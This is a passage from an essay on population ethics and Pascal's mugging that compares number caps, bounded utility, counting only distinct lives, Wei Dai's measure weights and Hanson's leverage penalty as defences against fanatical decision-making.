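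However, geometrism favours the best off. With r = 2, two people with a welfare of 10 have a combined value of 10 + 5 = 15, while one person with 16 and one with 0 have a value of 16, so the unequal pair ranks higher despite its lower total welfare. Sider mentions such distributive results and adds that a variant of the hermit story, with two hermits, is still a problem for the theory. He does not advocate it. The economists Asheim and Zuber later developed a version that avoids this bias by giving the most weight to the worst off.

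Of these four authors, only Hurka recommended the view, but Ng's argument gives it some support. Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion and cannot accept a preference for unequal, less happy populations has to reject the mere addition principle in some cases, and the number cap departs from it only gradually as the population grows.

### Choosing the cap

How gradually this happens depends on C, and none of these arguments supplies a value for it. Blackorby and colleagues complain that the view attaches moral significance to particular numbers of people. They doubt that anyone could say which populations count as "small" or "large" without considering how many people the solar system or the universe can support, which is a fact about constraints, not value. Bounding total utility raises a similar difficulty, because it requires choosing the size of the ceiling.

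In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) try to use an intuition to set the size. They imagine that the whole of human history, including the future, contains an enormous number of people, most of them much better off than anyone today. They expect most readers to deny that it would have been better if one happy present-day professor had never existed. To fit this intuition, the view has to be close to the total principle even for enormous populations, so it will often prefer much larger populations with much poorer lives. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as a general claim but accepts a great many instances of it.

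The smooth formula makes the connection exact. Suppose history contains n people whose average welfare is ten times the professor's. The professor's life does no harm only if n/(n + C) is at most one tenth, which requires C to be at least 9n. If C is exactly 9n, a large enough population can outweigh those n people whenever its average welfare exceeds one tenth of theirs, because n/(n + C) is also the fraction of their average welfare that the larger population must exceed. Lowering the level of welfare at which a new person does no harm therefore equally lowers the level at which a large enough population can outweigh everyone else. Spears and Stefánsson do not insist that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, and their argument does not refute the view for someone who is content to block only the most extreme cases.

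### From large populations to small probabilities

All these arguments compare outcomes that are certain. They apply to Pascal's mugging because of the parallel Cowen drew between the Repugnant Conclusion and Pascal's wager. Under the total principle, N people with low welfare ε are worth N × ε, and a low probability p of N people with welfare w is worth N × w × p. A large enough N makes either product arbitrarily large. If f(N), which is always below C, replaces N, the first product stays small when ε is small enough, and the second when p is small enough, however large N is.

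This protection weakens as C grows. Suppose the calibration argument is right, and history will contain 10^16 people whose average welfare is ten times the professor's. Then C must be at least 9 × 10^16. At that minimum, a 10^-16 chance of unlimited further people at the same average is worth about eight lives at that average, far more than five dollars. An agent that sets C high enough to count adding the professor as good may therefore have to pay the five dollars.

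Threats to create people and torture them raise a different difficulty. With C at 10 billion, V can't fall below −10 billion times the misery of an average victim, so extra victims soon stop mattering. But the formula also implies that adding a miserable person can be an improvement. If C people already exist with a welfare of −10, the standard for a newcomer is −5, so adding someone with a welfare of −4 raises V. Blackorby and colleagues report that Hurka suggested in 2000 using the number cap when average welfare is positive and the plain total otherwise. Adding miserable lives to a miserable world then always makes it worse. But if a mugger threatens to create enough victims to push the average below zero, the cap no longer applies and each further victim counts in full.

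### Equal benefits in a fixed population

The main attraction of a number cap over a bounded total is that, when the number of people n is fixed, an extra unit of welfare adds the same amount to V whoever receives it and however well off everyone already is. This is because V is then total welfare multiplied by the constant f(n)/n. Under a bounded total, U = C·W/(W + C), an extra unit adds less the higher total welfare W already is.

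Suppose 10 billion people exist and C is 10 billion. Raising everyone's welfare from 0 to 1 adds 5 billion to both U and V. Raising it from 9 to 10 adds another 5 billion to V but only about 91 million to U. Under U, the same benefit counts 55 times less because people were already doing well.

When the population is fixed, a number cap therefore keeps the utilitarian rule that Beckstead and Thomas cited against limits on goodness: a benefit to n people is n times as good as a benefit to one. The cap departs from this rule only when the number of people changes. If outcomes are certain, a bounded total also ranks populations of the same size by total welfare, so for these populations the two approaches differ only under risk, where a bounded total can reject a gamble that raises everyone's expected welfare.

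Some views in Hurka's family lack the attraction of counting equal benefits equally. Tarsney and Thomas describe a broader version that first applies another increasing function to average welfare, and it counts equal benefits equally only if that function is linear. Geometrism and its reversed version also lack this property, because a person's weight depends on rank.

### When the two remedies coincide

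Capping the number of persons that count still lets a single life contribute unlimited welfare, unless there is an upper limit on how good a life can be. If there is such a limit, total welfare can grow without bound only by adding people. Bounding the total then amounts to limiting how much additional people can contribute, and both the bound and the cap block fanaticism about every positive payoff. Blocking fanaticism about threats also requires a limit on how bad a life can be.

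Blocking the same gambles does not make the two functions the same. Give the bounded total a ceiling of C·m, which is also the limit on V, and write both in the same form:

U = Cm·W/(W + Cm) and V = Cm·W/(nm + Cm).

The denominator of U contains the actual total welfare W, while the denominator of V contains nm, the total welfare if everyone had the best possible life. U and V are equal when everyone has that life, and otherwise U is larger for any positive W. For example, 10 billion people at 100 and a trillion people at 1 both have a total welfare of a trillion. If m is 100 and C is 10 billion, U is 500 billion for both populations, and adding a few more people at 1 to the larger population would make it the better one according to U. The bounded total U still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, even with a ceiling on welfare per life. V is 500 billion for the happier population and about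 9.9 billion for the other.

No choice of curves removes this difference. Suppose some function g of total welfare always equalled f(n) × W/n. Then g(W)/W would equal f(n)/n for every total and every number of people. Since the same total can be spread over different numbers of people, both ratios would have to be constant. But then f(n) would be a multiple of n, and there would be no cap. Capping the total is equivalent to capping the number of people only when every life has the same fixed welfare.

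Whether welfare per life has a ceiling depends on what makes a life good. Parfit compares a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity" of muzak and potatoes. Each drab day is worth living, so if the value of days added up, the endless life would eventually be better. But Parfit holds that no amount of drab time could be as good for him as the century. If he is right, a mugger cannot create unlimited welfare merely by prolonging a mediocre life. The comparison does not limit how good an eternity of ecstasy could be.

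## Counting distinct persons only, or dividing a fixed weight among persons

A bounded total and a number cap both need a constant C, and nobody has a good argument for any particular value. Three proposals in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging* limit the influence of huge populations by a rule instead of a chosen number. Michael Vassar proposed counting only lives that differ from one another. Wei Dai proposed giving people less weight the more information it takes to locate them. Robin Hanson kept the victims' full value and argued that one person is very unlikely to control the fate of so many others.

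### Counting identical lives once

Nick Tarleton, another participant, introduced Vassar's rule to the discussion. Under this rule, any number of identical lives has the same utility as one. If a computer runs exactly the same happy life a million times, an agent that follows the rule counts one happy life. Tarleton thought this might solve the problem, since nobody could create 3^^^^3 people who were all different.

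Nearly all of the mugger's 3^^^3 victims would be exact duplicates of other victims, for a reason given in a blog post called *3^^^3 holes and <10^(3×10^31) pigeons (or vice versa)*. The post imagines a being with 10^30 parts, each of which can be in 10^30 different states. A human body has fewer parts than this, with about 10^28 atoms. The whole being has (10^30)^(10^30) = 10^(3×10^31) possible states. A tower of exponents made of five threes is already larger than that, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. A life is a sequence of states, so there are more possible lives than states. But even if a life ran through 10^53 states, there could be at most 10^(3×10^84) different lives, which is still less than the tower of five threes.

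Vassar's rule of counting only distinct persons works like a number cap with an extremely large C. It puts a finite limit on what a mugger can offer by multiplying persons, but the limit is much too high to stop the mugging. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's 2013 sequel to his original post, used a more modest figure of 10^10 neurons in a human brain. If each neuron is either on or off, there are 2^(10^10) possible brain states, or about 10 to the power of 3 billion. Suppose the mugger offers to save one person for each possible state, and his million-bit story again has a probability of about 10^-301,030. The expected number of lives saved is still about 10 to the power of 3 billion. The agent would refuse only if the story took about 10 billion bits to specify.

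Counting only distinct persons also requires a reason for ignoring duplicates. One commenter in the 2007 thread imagined a million identical copies of a person in stasis, and someone who destroys all but one. This seems much less bad than killing a million different people. Another commenter imagined that time is circular, so that every event recurs infinitely often. It would be odd if every choice then had infinite consequences, because the repetition doesn't seem to change how much any choice matters.

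The post about pigeons adds an argument from engineering. Two computers running the same AI on the same inputs look like two minds, but an engineer could also build one machine in which every chip has a mirror-image twin on top of it, separated by a thin insulating layer. The voltage is always the same on both sides, so the layer does nothing, and without it the machine is just a computer with thicker wires. If the twin chips amount to a second mind, removing this useless layer kills someone. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues more generally that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined, so it cannot matter.

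Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends the opposite view, which he calls Duplication, that two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences, even if the experiences are indistinguishable. He considers almost the same machine and thinks the insulation does make the difference. Without the insulation, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would send current through the lower half, so the two halves act as one computer. With it, each half would respond separately if its inputs changed, even if those inputs never change. He accepts the strange consequence that imperfect separation can produce a fractional number of experiences.

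Bostrom argues against counting identical experiences only once, partly on ethical grounds. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If identical experiences count once, the copy adds no pain, and there is no objection to making it. The same reasoning has worse results in an infinite universe, which Bostrom considered likely on the cosmological data of the time. Random processes in such a universe would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so no one could cause any pain or pleasure that did not already exist.

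He also argues that people could no longer learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the cosmic background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, and others mistakenly measure it at 3.1. A reading of 2.7 is evidence that the true temperature is about 2.7, because far more observers get that reading if it is correct. But if identical experiences count only once, there are as many mistaken readings as correct ones.

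The infinite universe is a serious problem for Vassar's rule. Because identical deaths happen elsewhere anyway, the rule gives no weight to the mugger's threat, but it also gives no value to a malaria net. A defender could apply the rule only to copies that are close together, such as those on the mugger's computer. This fits an observation in the post about pigeons that people are more willing to count two identical machines as two when the machines are further apart. But it is hard to see why distance should matter so much.

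A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* pointed out that counting each copy of an experience separately seems to imply that we should find one moment of pure bliss and copy it endlessly, even if this means replacing everyone on Earth with the computer that runs the copies. Another replied that this follows only if nothing matters except the sum of happy moments. A number cap would also limit the value of the copies, without denying that each one is a separate experience.

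The two views lead to different choices under risk. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case in which humanity lives in 100 identical simulations that do not communicate. If their operators could either keep one simulation running for certain or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100, someone who counts every copy should be indifferent. Under Vassar's rule, the certain option is 100 times better, because one copy is worth as much as all of them. A small difference between copies is enough to change the count. A commenter on the post about pigeons noted that two copies are no longer identical once someone hurts one of them.

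### Dividing a universe's weight among its people

Wei Dai started from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. The branches have unequal weights, or "measures", and he argued that people who accept the interpretation already care less about their future selves in branches with low measure. An altruist could likewise care less about other people who have low measure. He proposed that a person's measure should be 2^-L, where L is the total number of bits needed to specify the person's universe and then locate the person inside it.

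Suppose the shortest program for a universe is 10 bits long, so its prior probability is 2^-10, or 1/1024. Four people live there, and each has a binary address.

| Person | Address | Total bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 11 | 1/2048 |
| Ben | 10 | 12 | 1/4096 |
| Carl | 110 | 13 | 1/8192 |
| Dora | 111 | 13 | 1/8192 |

The weights add up to exactly 1/1024, and they could not add up to more. No address can be the beginning of another, because then nobody could tell where the shorter one ended. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the results begin with a particular k-digit address is 2^-k, and they can begin with at most one address. These chances therefore sum to at most 1, and the weights sum to at most 1/1024. If the universe contained 3^^^^3 people, their average weight could be no more than 1/1024 divided by 3^^^^3.

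If no life can have a welfare above m, the people in a universe contribute at most m times its prior probability. Those probabilities sum to at most 1, so the total over all universes is at most m. If misery is also bounded, the expected utilities that failed to converge in de Blanc's theorem now converge. Extra victims cannot raise the value of the mugger's story above the limit for its universe. But the agent still has to compare the story with people on Earth, who get only a small share of their own universe's weight. Suppose it takes 300 bits to locate the Earth and 33 more to pick out one of its inhabitants. If five dollars is worth one four-hundredth of a life, the agent can safely ignore the mugger only if his story adds about 342 bits or more to the description of ordinary physics, which a story of a million bits easily does.

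Because each weight already includes the prior probability of the person's universe, an agent that multiplies by that probability again counts it twice. Wei Dai's example has two universes with one observer each, where the second observer has twice the measure of the first. Each observer guesses which universe she is in and wins a prize if she is right. The guess "second" should therefore get twice the weight of "first". She can express this as a probability of 2/3 with equally important prizes, or she can treat both observers as real and give the second one's prize twice the importance. If she does both, "second" wrongly gets four times the weight. If a correct "first" pays 3 and a correct "second" pays 1, the proper comparison is 3 against 2, so she should guess "first", but double counting makes it 3 against 4 and leads her to guess "second".

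Wei Dai suggested that she could avoid the mistake by asking which guess she would want everyone with her perceptions and memories to make, in every universe that exists, instead of asking which universe she is in. He admitted that this might not work for someone who rejects the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically possible universe exists. Such a person can apply the probability to the universe and the weight only to the address. In the example, Ann's weight is then 1/2, and the four weights sum to 1.

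That looks like a weighted version of average welfare, and Nick Bostrom asked in the thread whether this was what Wei Dai meant. Yudkowsky raised the related worry that adding a very happy person to a universe of 100 extremely happy people would make it worse by reducing the weight of the others. Wei Dai said it would not, because an address is a position in space and time, and a newcomer occupies an empty one without making anyone else's harder to specify. In a universe of fixed size, the view therefore works much like the total principle, and it differs from the average principle until people fill every available position.

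Yudkowsky then asked whether his own life was losing value as the universe expanded, since it took more and more information to locate him. Wei Dai accepted this, but replied that everyone else's value was shrinking by the same factor, so no preference would change. This is a good answer if the agent knows how big the universe is. Suppose instead that the universe is equally likely to have 1,000 or 1,000,000 possible positions, and that a fixed weight is divided equally among them. The agent would rather help one person if the universe is small than 900 people if it is large, even though having more space around them makes nobody worse off.

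In his other objection, Yudkowsky asked whether he would become more valuable if he built a giant, uniquely shaped arrow in orbit that pointed at him, since a very simple program could then find him by scanning the universe for the arrow. Wei Dai called this a more serious problem and replied that the arrow would also raise the value of everyone nearby by almost the same factor.

That depends on what the arrow points at. Suppose again that each person on Earth has an address of 333 bits, and that a program can find the arrow with 100. If the arrow marks only the Earth, everyone needs the same 33 extra bits, so everyone gains equally. If it marks one person, that person might need only one extra bit, while the others need about 34. Everyone still gains enormously, but the marked person ends up with 2^33 times the weight of anyone else, about as much as the rest of humanity put together. Wei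 Dai's reply does not cover this case, and it is hard to believe that people could increase their moral importance by building a landmark.

Wei Dai shared some of Yudkowsky's doubts and said the whole approach might be wrong. But he thought that some discount of this kind was unavoidable, because expected utilities would not converge without one, and that people already used something similar. With a complicated enough interpretation, the movements of atoms in a rock can represent the thoughts of a mind. He asked why anyone ignores these "rock-minds", if not because finding them takes so much information.

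### The improbability of controlling everyone else

Hanson's proposal concerns what the agent should believe. He suggested that a random person's claim to control the fate of a great many people should have little to do with what actually happens to them. Yudkowsky restated this numerically, arguing that if 3^^^^3 people exist, at most one of them can have sole control over what happens to all the others. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore give itself a chance of no more than about 1/3^^^^3 of being that person. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Pascal's Mugging* notes that this probability penalty is of the same order as the payoff.

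Let N be the number of victims, each with a welfare of 1, and let q be the probability that the mugger's story is true, setting aside who is in control.

| Rule | Probability | Value of the victims | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | q | N | qN |
| Weight of 1/N for each victim | q | 1 | q |
| Leverage penalty | q/N | N | q |

Dividing the probability by N has the same effect on the product as dividing the value by N. If q is 10^-16, the threat is worth 10^-16 of a life in both cases, and adding arrows does not increase it. An agent that applied both the penalty and the weight would divide by N twice, which is the same mistake as Wei Dai's double counting.

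The two rules differ, however. Under the leverage penalty, saving N people for certain is still N times as good as saving one, so the repugnant conclusion remains. The agent is also still reckless, because its utility has no upper limit. The penalty only implies that the agent should rarely, if ever, meet a payoff large enough to outweigh its improbability. The penalty covers only stories about control over many people, so it does not obviously apply to a promise of one enormously long life.

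Yudkowsky had earlier rejected a cruder idea, that outcomes are less probable just because they are very bad. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and they could not dismiss the possibility just because it would kill everyone. Hanson's penalty avoids this objection because it depends on how rare it is to be in a position of control, not on how much harm could result. The bomb's designers were a small fraction of humanity, but they had more than enough evidence of their position to overcome the penalty.

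Another participant objected that the mugger could tell his victims that they were victims. Since nobody has told the agent this, she knows that she isn't one of them, and the number of victims no longer seems relevant to who she is. Solomonoff induction gives a probability to each complete description of a world, and a world where the mugger's story is true has a fairly short description. The objector concluded that the penalty would require a different starting point, one that also supports the "doomsday argument" that humanity probably has no vast future, because if it did, people alive today would be improbably early. Yudkowsky thought that most minds in such worlds are still powerless, whatever they know about themselves. They disagreed over whether initial probabilities belong to worlds or to positions within worlds.

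The counting argument also assumes that only a few decisions determine what happens to each person. *Pascal's Muggle* allows for ten people sharing control and ten decisive occasions in a life, which only raises the limit to 100/N. A commenter proposed a world that seems to avoid this limit, in which a being runs simulations of human history one after another. In each simulation, it offers a few people the chance to keep one speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex (10^(10^100)) simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion receives such an offer, so enormous influence is not very rare. But if most people refuse, each later simulation receives specks from up to a googolplex earlier refusals, far more than its inhabitants could notice in their lifetimes. The example therefore works only if lives can get worse without limit.

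The leverage penalty is not enough by itself. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save 3^^^3 people for five dollars, and his target assigns this a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3. The expected number of lives saved is one, which is well worth five dollars. She then haggles him down to a penny for saving 1/500 as many people. The probability is now 500 times higher, so the expected number is still one. If every such story is worth one expected life, the sum over all possible stories is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. A story that takes K bits to specify is then worth about 2^-K expected lives, however many people it involves, and the sum converges.

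Yudkowsky also looked for a kind of reality in which these probabilities would be correct. The best candidate he found was a multiverse in which each universe has an amount of reality proportional to 2^-K, divided among everything inside it. If N people share a universe's reality equally, each gets 2^-K/N. This is very close to Wei Dai's weight for how much to care about each person, although Yudkowsky arrived at it by asking what to believe.

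### Strong evidence for an enormous claim

A probability of one in a googolplex is so low that no evidence could raise it to a reasonable level. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the target refuses to pay a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives, and he responds by tearing open the sky. She now believes that he has extraordinary powers, but still doesn't believe that he can save that many people. To overcome the penalty, she would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Her eyes send her brain about a megabit per second, or about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. Long before the evidence was strong enough, it would be more likely that her neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination than that the mugger was telling the truth.

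The same rule can lead scientists to reject theories that fit the evidence. A physicist in the story discovers simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. But if the equations are true, future people could use dark energy to create a googolplex lives, and the present generation could prevent this by destroying itself. That would give people today far too much influence, so her colleague says the equations must be wrong. He could still use them to predict what telescopes will see, but he would have to be certain, without evidence, that something will stop anyone from exploiting dark energy.

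Ordinary large numbers do not cause this trouble. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support around 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived on Earth. He estimates the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10^-68. Overcoming this takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which anyone can get by looking around a room, if only people on Earth have such experiences. The penalty therefore does not require people to deny that they are in an unusually influential position.

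For larger numbers, Yudkowsky first pointed out that the agent can act sensibly even while she disbelieves the mugger. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth about saving 3^^^3 people. Seeing it raises the probability that he is telling the truth from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so she hands over the five dollars. She would do the same if he had offered to save 3^^^4 lives, because the number of lives cancels out and the result depends only on the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky found this less foolish than ignoring the sky, but he was uneasy about an agent that pays when it is almost certain that paying will do no good.

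His preferred answer was that someone who saw the sky open should question the probability she started with. A well-calibrated person should almost never meet strong evidence for something she had considered that improbable. If she does, she has probably misjudged either the evidence or the original probability. He would pay the mugger and listen carefully to where his reasoning had gone wrong.

The mugger can reply that if evidence a human brain could receive would convince the agent, her present probability cannot be as low as 1/3^^^3. By Yudkowsky's very generous estimate, no lifetime of experience could favour a hypothesis by more than 10^(10^26) to one. Her present probability would then have to be at least about 10^-(10^26). At that probability, 3^^^3 lives are worth far more than five dollars, so she should pay now, before seeing any evidence.

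Yudkowsky refused, and admitted that this made his beliefs logically inconsistent. He defended the inconsistency as a result of limited computing power. A mathematician may give an unproved theorem a probability of 50% and raise it to 91% after seeing a helpful lemma. The theorem followed from her axioms all along, but she has learned more about what they imply. Similarly, the agent could learn from seeing a hole in the sky that she had miscalculated her prior, but not from merely imagining one. This is a reasonable description of how a careful person would react, but it leaves open how much evidence should trigger the reconsideration and what the new probability should be. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the procedure was underspecified, and later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

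## Fanatical payoffs that each limit lets through

Most of the muggers so far have threatened to kill an enormous number of people or offered to save them. A mugger who knows that his target limits how much numbers count can make a different kind of threat, and commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought of several.

### Pigs instead of people

One commenter had the mugger threaten to create a factory farm of 3^^^^^3 pigs instead of killing 3^^^^3 people. If each pig's suffering counts for something and the amounts add up, the farm is far worse than the killings, because the extra arrow increases the number of victims by enough to outweigh any ordinary difference in importance between a person and a pig.

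A number cap does not block this threat if it applies only to persons and the agent adds up animal suffering without limit. The agent can fix this by counting pigs and people together, or by giving pigs their own cap. Suppose C is 10 billion, each pig has a welfare of −1, and there are 10 billion people with an average welfare of 10, so that V is 50 billion before the pigs are added. If pigs and people share a cap, pigs make up almost the whole population and V falls to nearly −10 billion. If pigs have a separate cap of 10 billion, the people still contribute 50 billion and the pigs subtract at most 10 billion. The farm therefore lowers V by at most 60 billion with a shared cap and 10 billion with separate ones, and at a probability of 10^-16 the agent keeps its five dollars either way.

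Under the shared cap, contented pigs with a welfare of 1 would also reduce V, from 50 billion to about 10 billion, because they lower the average. A mugger with a more believable story could then extort money by threatening to create happy pigs. Separate caps avoid this, but they must add up to a finite number, because if every possible species had its own limit of 10 billion, the mugger could keep adding species. Another participant noted that the example would work equally well with rocks if pigs qualify as minds.

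A bounded total stops a threat to 3^^^^3 pigs as long as the total includes animal welfare and has a floor. Wei Dai's weights work too, because locating a pig takes an address just as locating a person does. Hanson's leverage penalty is less reliable, because it assumes that the agent could have been one of the victims. An agent considering a mugger's offer can tell that she is not a pig, so the number of pigs may not make her position any less probable. One participant suggested limiting the difference in probability between threats to people and threats to pigs. If creating 3^^^^3 people is at most N times less probable than creating 3^^^^3 pigs, the threat to the pigs is worth only about N in expectation.

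In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky mentions a version of the penalty that applies to "causal nodes", the points in a network of causes and effects, rather than to minds. A randomly chosen node has a chance of at most about 100/N of being in a unique position to influence N others, whether those others belong to people, pigs or rocks.

### One giant mind or one very long life

A threat to a single victim gets around most of these rules. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* asked about a giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3^^^^3 people. The mugger could also choose an ordinary person, keep them alive with a drug, and torment them for 3^^^3 years. A number cap has no effect on either threat, since f(1) is practically 1. Counting only distinct persons doesn't help when there is only one, and that person's address need not be longer than anyone else's. A leverage penalty that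 counts persons also makes little difference, because control over one other person is so common.

Counting units smaller than a person helps with the long life. If the agent counts distinct brain states instead of persons, the torment eventually stops getting worse, because a human brain has only finitely many states. If each moment of a life has its own address, the weights of all the moments still add up to at most 1. The leverage penalty on causal nodes also applies, because 3^^^3 years of experience contain at least that many events.

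The giant mind is harder to deal with. If its importance comes from its size, it contains an enormous number of nodes, and the commenter thought the agent should then expect to be a figment inside it. But a mind might matter just as much without being large, like Nozick's utility monster. Only a limit on welfare itself would stop a mugger who threatened such a mind.

Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams for the classic statement of the view that extra years of happy life have limited value, though they doubt it. Williams argued that an endless human life would become tedious. Even if he is right, his argument gives no reason to expect a limit for minds that do not get bored, and the mugger can choose to talk about such minds. The limit therefore has to cover every possible mind, and that requires a more general argument than his.

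Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, show how much trouble a single life can cause. They continue Bostrom's dialogue, in which the mugger offers days of bliss to Pascal alone. This time Pascal is careful. He says that the probability of receiving x promised days is

1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)),

so every promise is worth less than a millionth of a day. He also expects the mugger to promise x days with probability 1/2^x, which makes the whole offer worth a few billionths of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss and says she has assured him that if he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise the same. The factor 2^x cancels Pascal's 1/2^x. The terms of his sum now rise towards a millionth of a day instead of shrinking, and the sum is infinite. Pascal gives the story about the colleagues a probability of 10^-18, but an infinite sum divided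 by 10^18 is still infinite.

A ceiling on welfare per life solves this. If no life can be worth more than 10 billion happy days, the colleagues together cannot give Pascal more than that, however many there are. At a probability of 10^-18, their promises are worth at most 10^-8 of a happy day.

Hiller and Hasan prefer a solution without a ceiling. A stranger points out that beings Pascal has not met might reward him for keeping his wallet. Hiller and Hasan argue that if many such rewards weigh against the mugger's offer and are symmetrical with it, Pascal can ignore the offer. This is reasonable when there is no evidence for a stranger's claim. But with unbounded utility the two sides must balance almost exactly, and any evidence that even slightly favours the mugger can upset the balance.

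Without a ceiling on total utility, infinite payoffs are also a problem, and capping the number of persons who count does not prevent it. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent who is reckless about the length of a life must prefer any chance of an endless happy life to the certainty of any finite life. For any finite life and any probability p, a chance p of some much longer finite life is better, and a chance p of an endless life is at least as good as that. The main reason not to smoke might then be that not smoking slightly improves a person's chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly matter.

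### Combining the cap with a ceiling on welfare

If the number cap covers every being with welfare, a ceiling of m on each life keeps V below C·m, and a floor of −m keeps it above −C·m. No two outcomes can then differ in V by more than 2·C·m, which is 2 trillion if C is 10 billion and m is 100. This limit holds for threats only if the cap also applies when average welfare is negative, which rules out Hurka's suggestion of using the plain total in those cases.

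The combination bounds utility only if nothing except welfare has unlimited value. Otherwise a mugger can promise unlimited beauty, as he could under Temkin and Cowen's limit on points for welfare. A ceiling on total welfare has the same problem, because it applies only to W. To avoid it, the agent has to apply the ceiling to the utility of the whole outcome.

Two participants in the *Pascal's Mugging* thread proposed a limit that does not depend on persons or welfare. The utility of an outcome would grow no faster than the length of its shortest description. Describing a million real, varied people takes many more bits than describing one, so their lives would still count for more. But a short program could generate all of the mugger's victims. Under this limit, a million-bit story could be worth no more than about a million units, whatever it was about, so the agent would ignore it at a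 probability of 10^-301,030. One of the two added that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies does not feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3, and Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for insensitivity to scale.

This rule blocks each threat, but the sum that gives expected utility may still diverge. Suppose hypothesis n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits to describe, using logarithms to base 2. Its probability is then about 1/(n × (log n)²). If its utility is about log n, it contributes about 1/(n × log n) to expected utility, and the sum of these terms grows without limit, although very slowly. Under a fixed ceiling, the sum converges.

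### Threats measured in utility

In the same thread, Nick Tarleton suggested discussing a simpler threat, in which the mugger creates 3^^^^3 units of disutility, as measured by the agent's own utility function, by unspecified means. Tarleton noted that Vassar's rule about identical lives is irrelevant to this version. Any other rule that only restricts how the agent counts persons is also irrelevant to it.

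If utility has a floor and a ceiling, the loss the mugger describes is impossible. An agent whose utility always lies between −10 billion and 10 billion cannot lose 3^^^^3 units, just as nobody can have a 300% chance of winning a lottery. The agent can reject the claim without any evidence about the mugger's powers.

Another participant thought that the threat fails even without a ceiling. He asked what a unit of disutility is, how there could be so many, and how the agent could know that the mugger's idea of disutility matched its own. The agent would have to work out what the claim means before it could assign a probability to it. This is a fair objection to a stranger's threat, but the underlying problem remains. If the agent's utility function is unbounded below, some outcome is that bad, and the mugger might be able to bring it about.

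A commenter later came up with a threat that adjusts itself to the agent's doubts. The mugger demands five dollars or he will do something whose disutility equals twice that of losing five dollars, divided by the probability that his statement is true. If c is the value of five dollars and p is that probability, the threatened loss is 2c/p. Multiplying by p gives an expected loss of 2c, so the agent should always pay c to avoid it. (The statement refers to its own probability, so it may not have a well-defined one.)

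If utility is bounded between −C and C, the mugger can carry out this threat only if 2c/p is at most 2C, so p must be at least c/C. If C is 10 billion and five dollars is worth one four-hundredth of a life, p must be at least 2.5 × 10^-13. If p is lower, the mugger can't carry out the threat, and the agent can keep its money. When p is high, the formula describes an ordinary mugging. One participant replied that he would rather lose twenty dollars than be kicked in the groin, and that a nearby attacker who tried to kick him would probably succeed.

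### How high the limit can be

A ceiling rules out every sufficiently improbable offer, but the agent still accepts some very improbable ones. Suppose it can give up one life for certain in exchange for a probability p of saving N lives, where each life has a welfare of 1 and utility is C·N/(N + C). If p is 2/C, the agent accepts once N exceeds C. If p is 1.01/C, N has to exceed about 100C. At 1/C or below, no number of lives is enough. The table shows this threshold for several limits discussed earlier.

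| Basis for the limit | C, in lives | Threshold for giving up one life |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly more than the present population | 10^10 | 10^-10 |
| A history of 10^16 people, calibrated to the professor | 9 × 10^16 | about 10^-17 |
| Yudkowsky's estimate for the reachable universe | 10^80 | 10^-80 |
| All possible states of a brain with 10^10 on-off neurons | about 10^(3×10^9) | about 10^-(3×10^9) |

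One commenter in the 2007 thread used this relationship as a test. If an agent's utilities differ by a factor of X, the agent may become a fanatic about events with a probability of 1/X, so someone who thinks it silly to act on such a probability has utilities that cover a narrower range. Another participant replied that the feeling of silliness could be the mistake. The test is still useful because most people have some idea of what odds they would accept, but almost nobody has an opinion about the maximum value of a universe.

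As p rises past 1/C, the most the agent would give up grows gradually, to about three lives at a probability of 3/C and about ten at 10/C, so the agent does not suddenly become fanatical. This is an advantage over ignoring low probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas consider a rule that disregards the most extreme outcomes of a gamble, except to break ties, when their combined probability is below 0.00001. An agent that follows this rule but has unbounded utility would still give up any finite payoff for a large enough payoff at a probability of 0.000011, which is hardly less objectionable than doing so at 0.00001.

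The limit C can be much higher than the present population if fantastic stories are improbable enough. A story that takes K bits to specify has a probability of about 2^-K, so the agent will not give up a life for it if C is below 2^K. *Pascal's Muggle* uses the example of 332 bits, which gives a probability of about 10^-100. If every story about magical powers takes at least that many bits, the agent can set C at 10^80, care about everyone who might ever live in the reachable universe, and still refuse to give up a life to the mugger.

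Under the duplicates rule, the limit is far above this range, as the last row of the table shows. At a probability of 10^-100, an offer to save one person for each possible brain state is still worth about 10^(3×10^9 − 100) lives, and the agent would give up every life on Earth for it.

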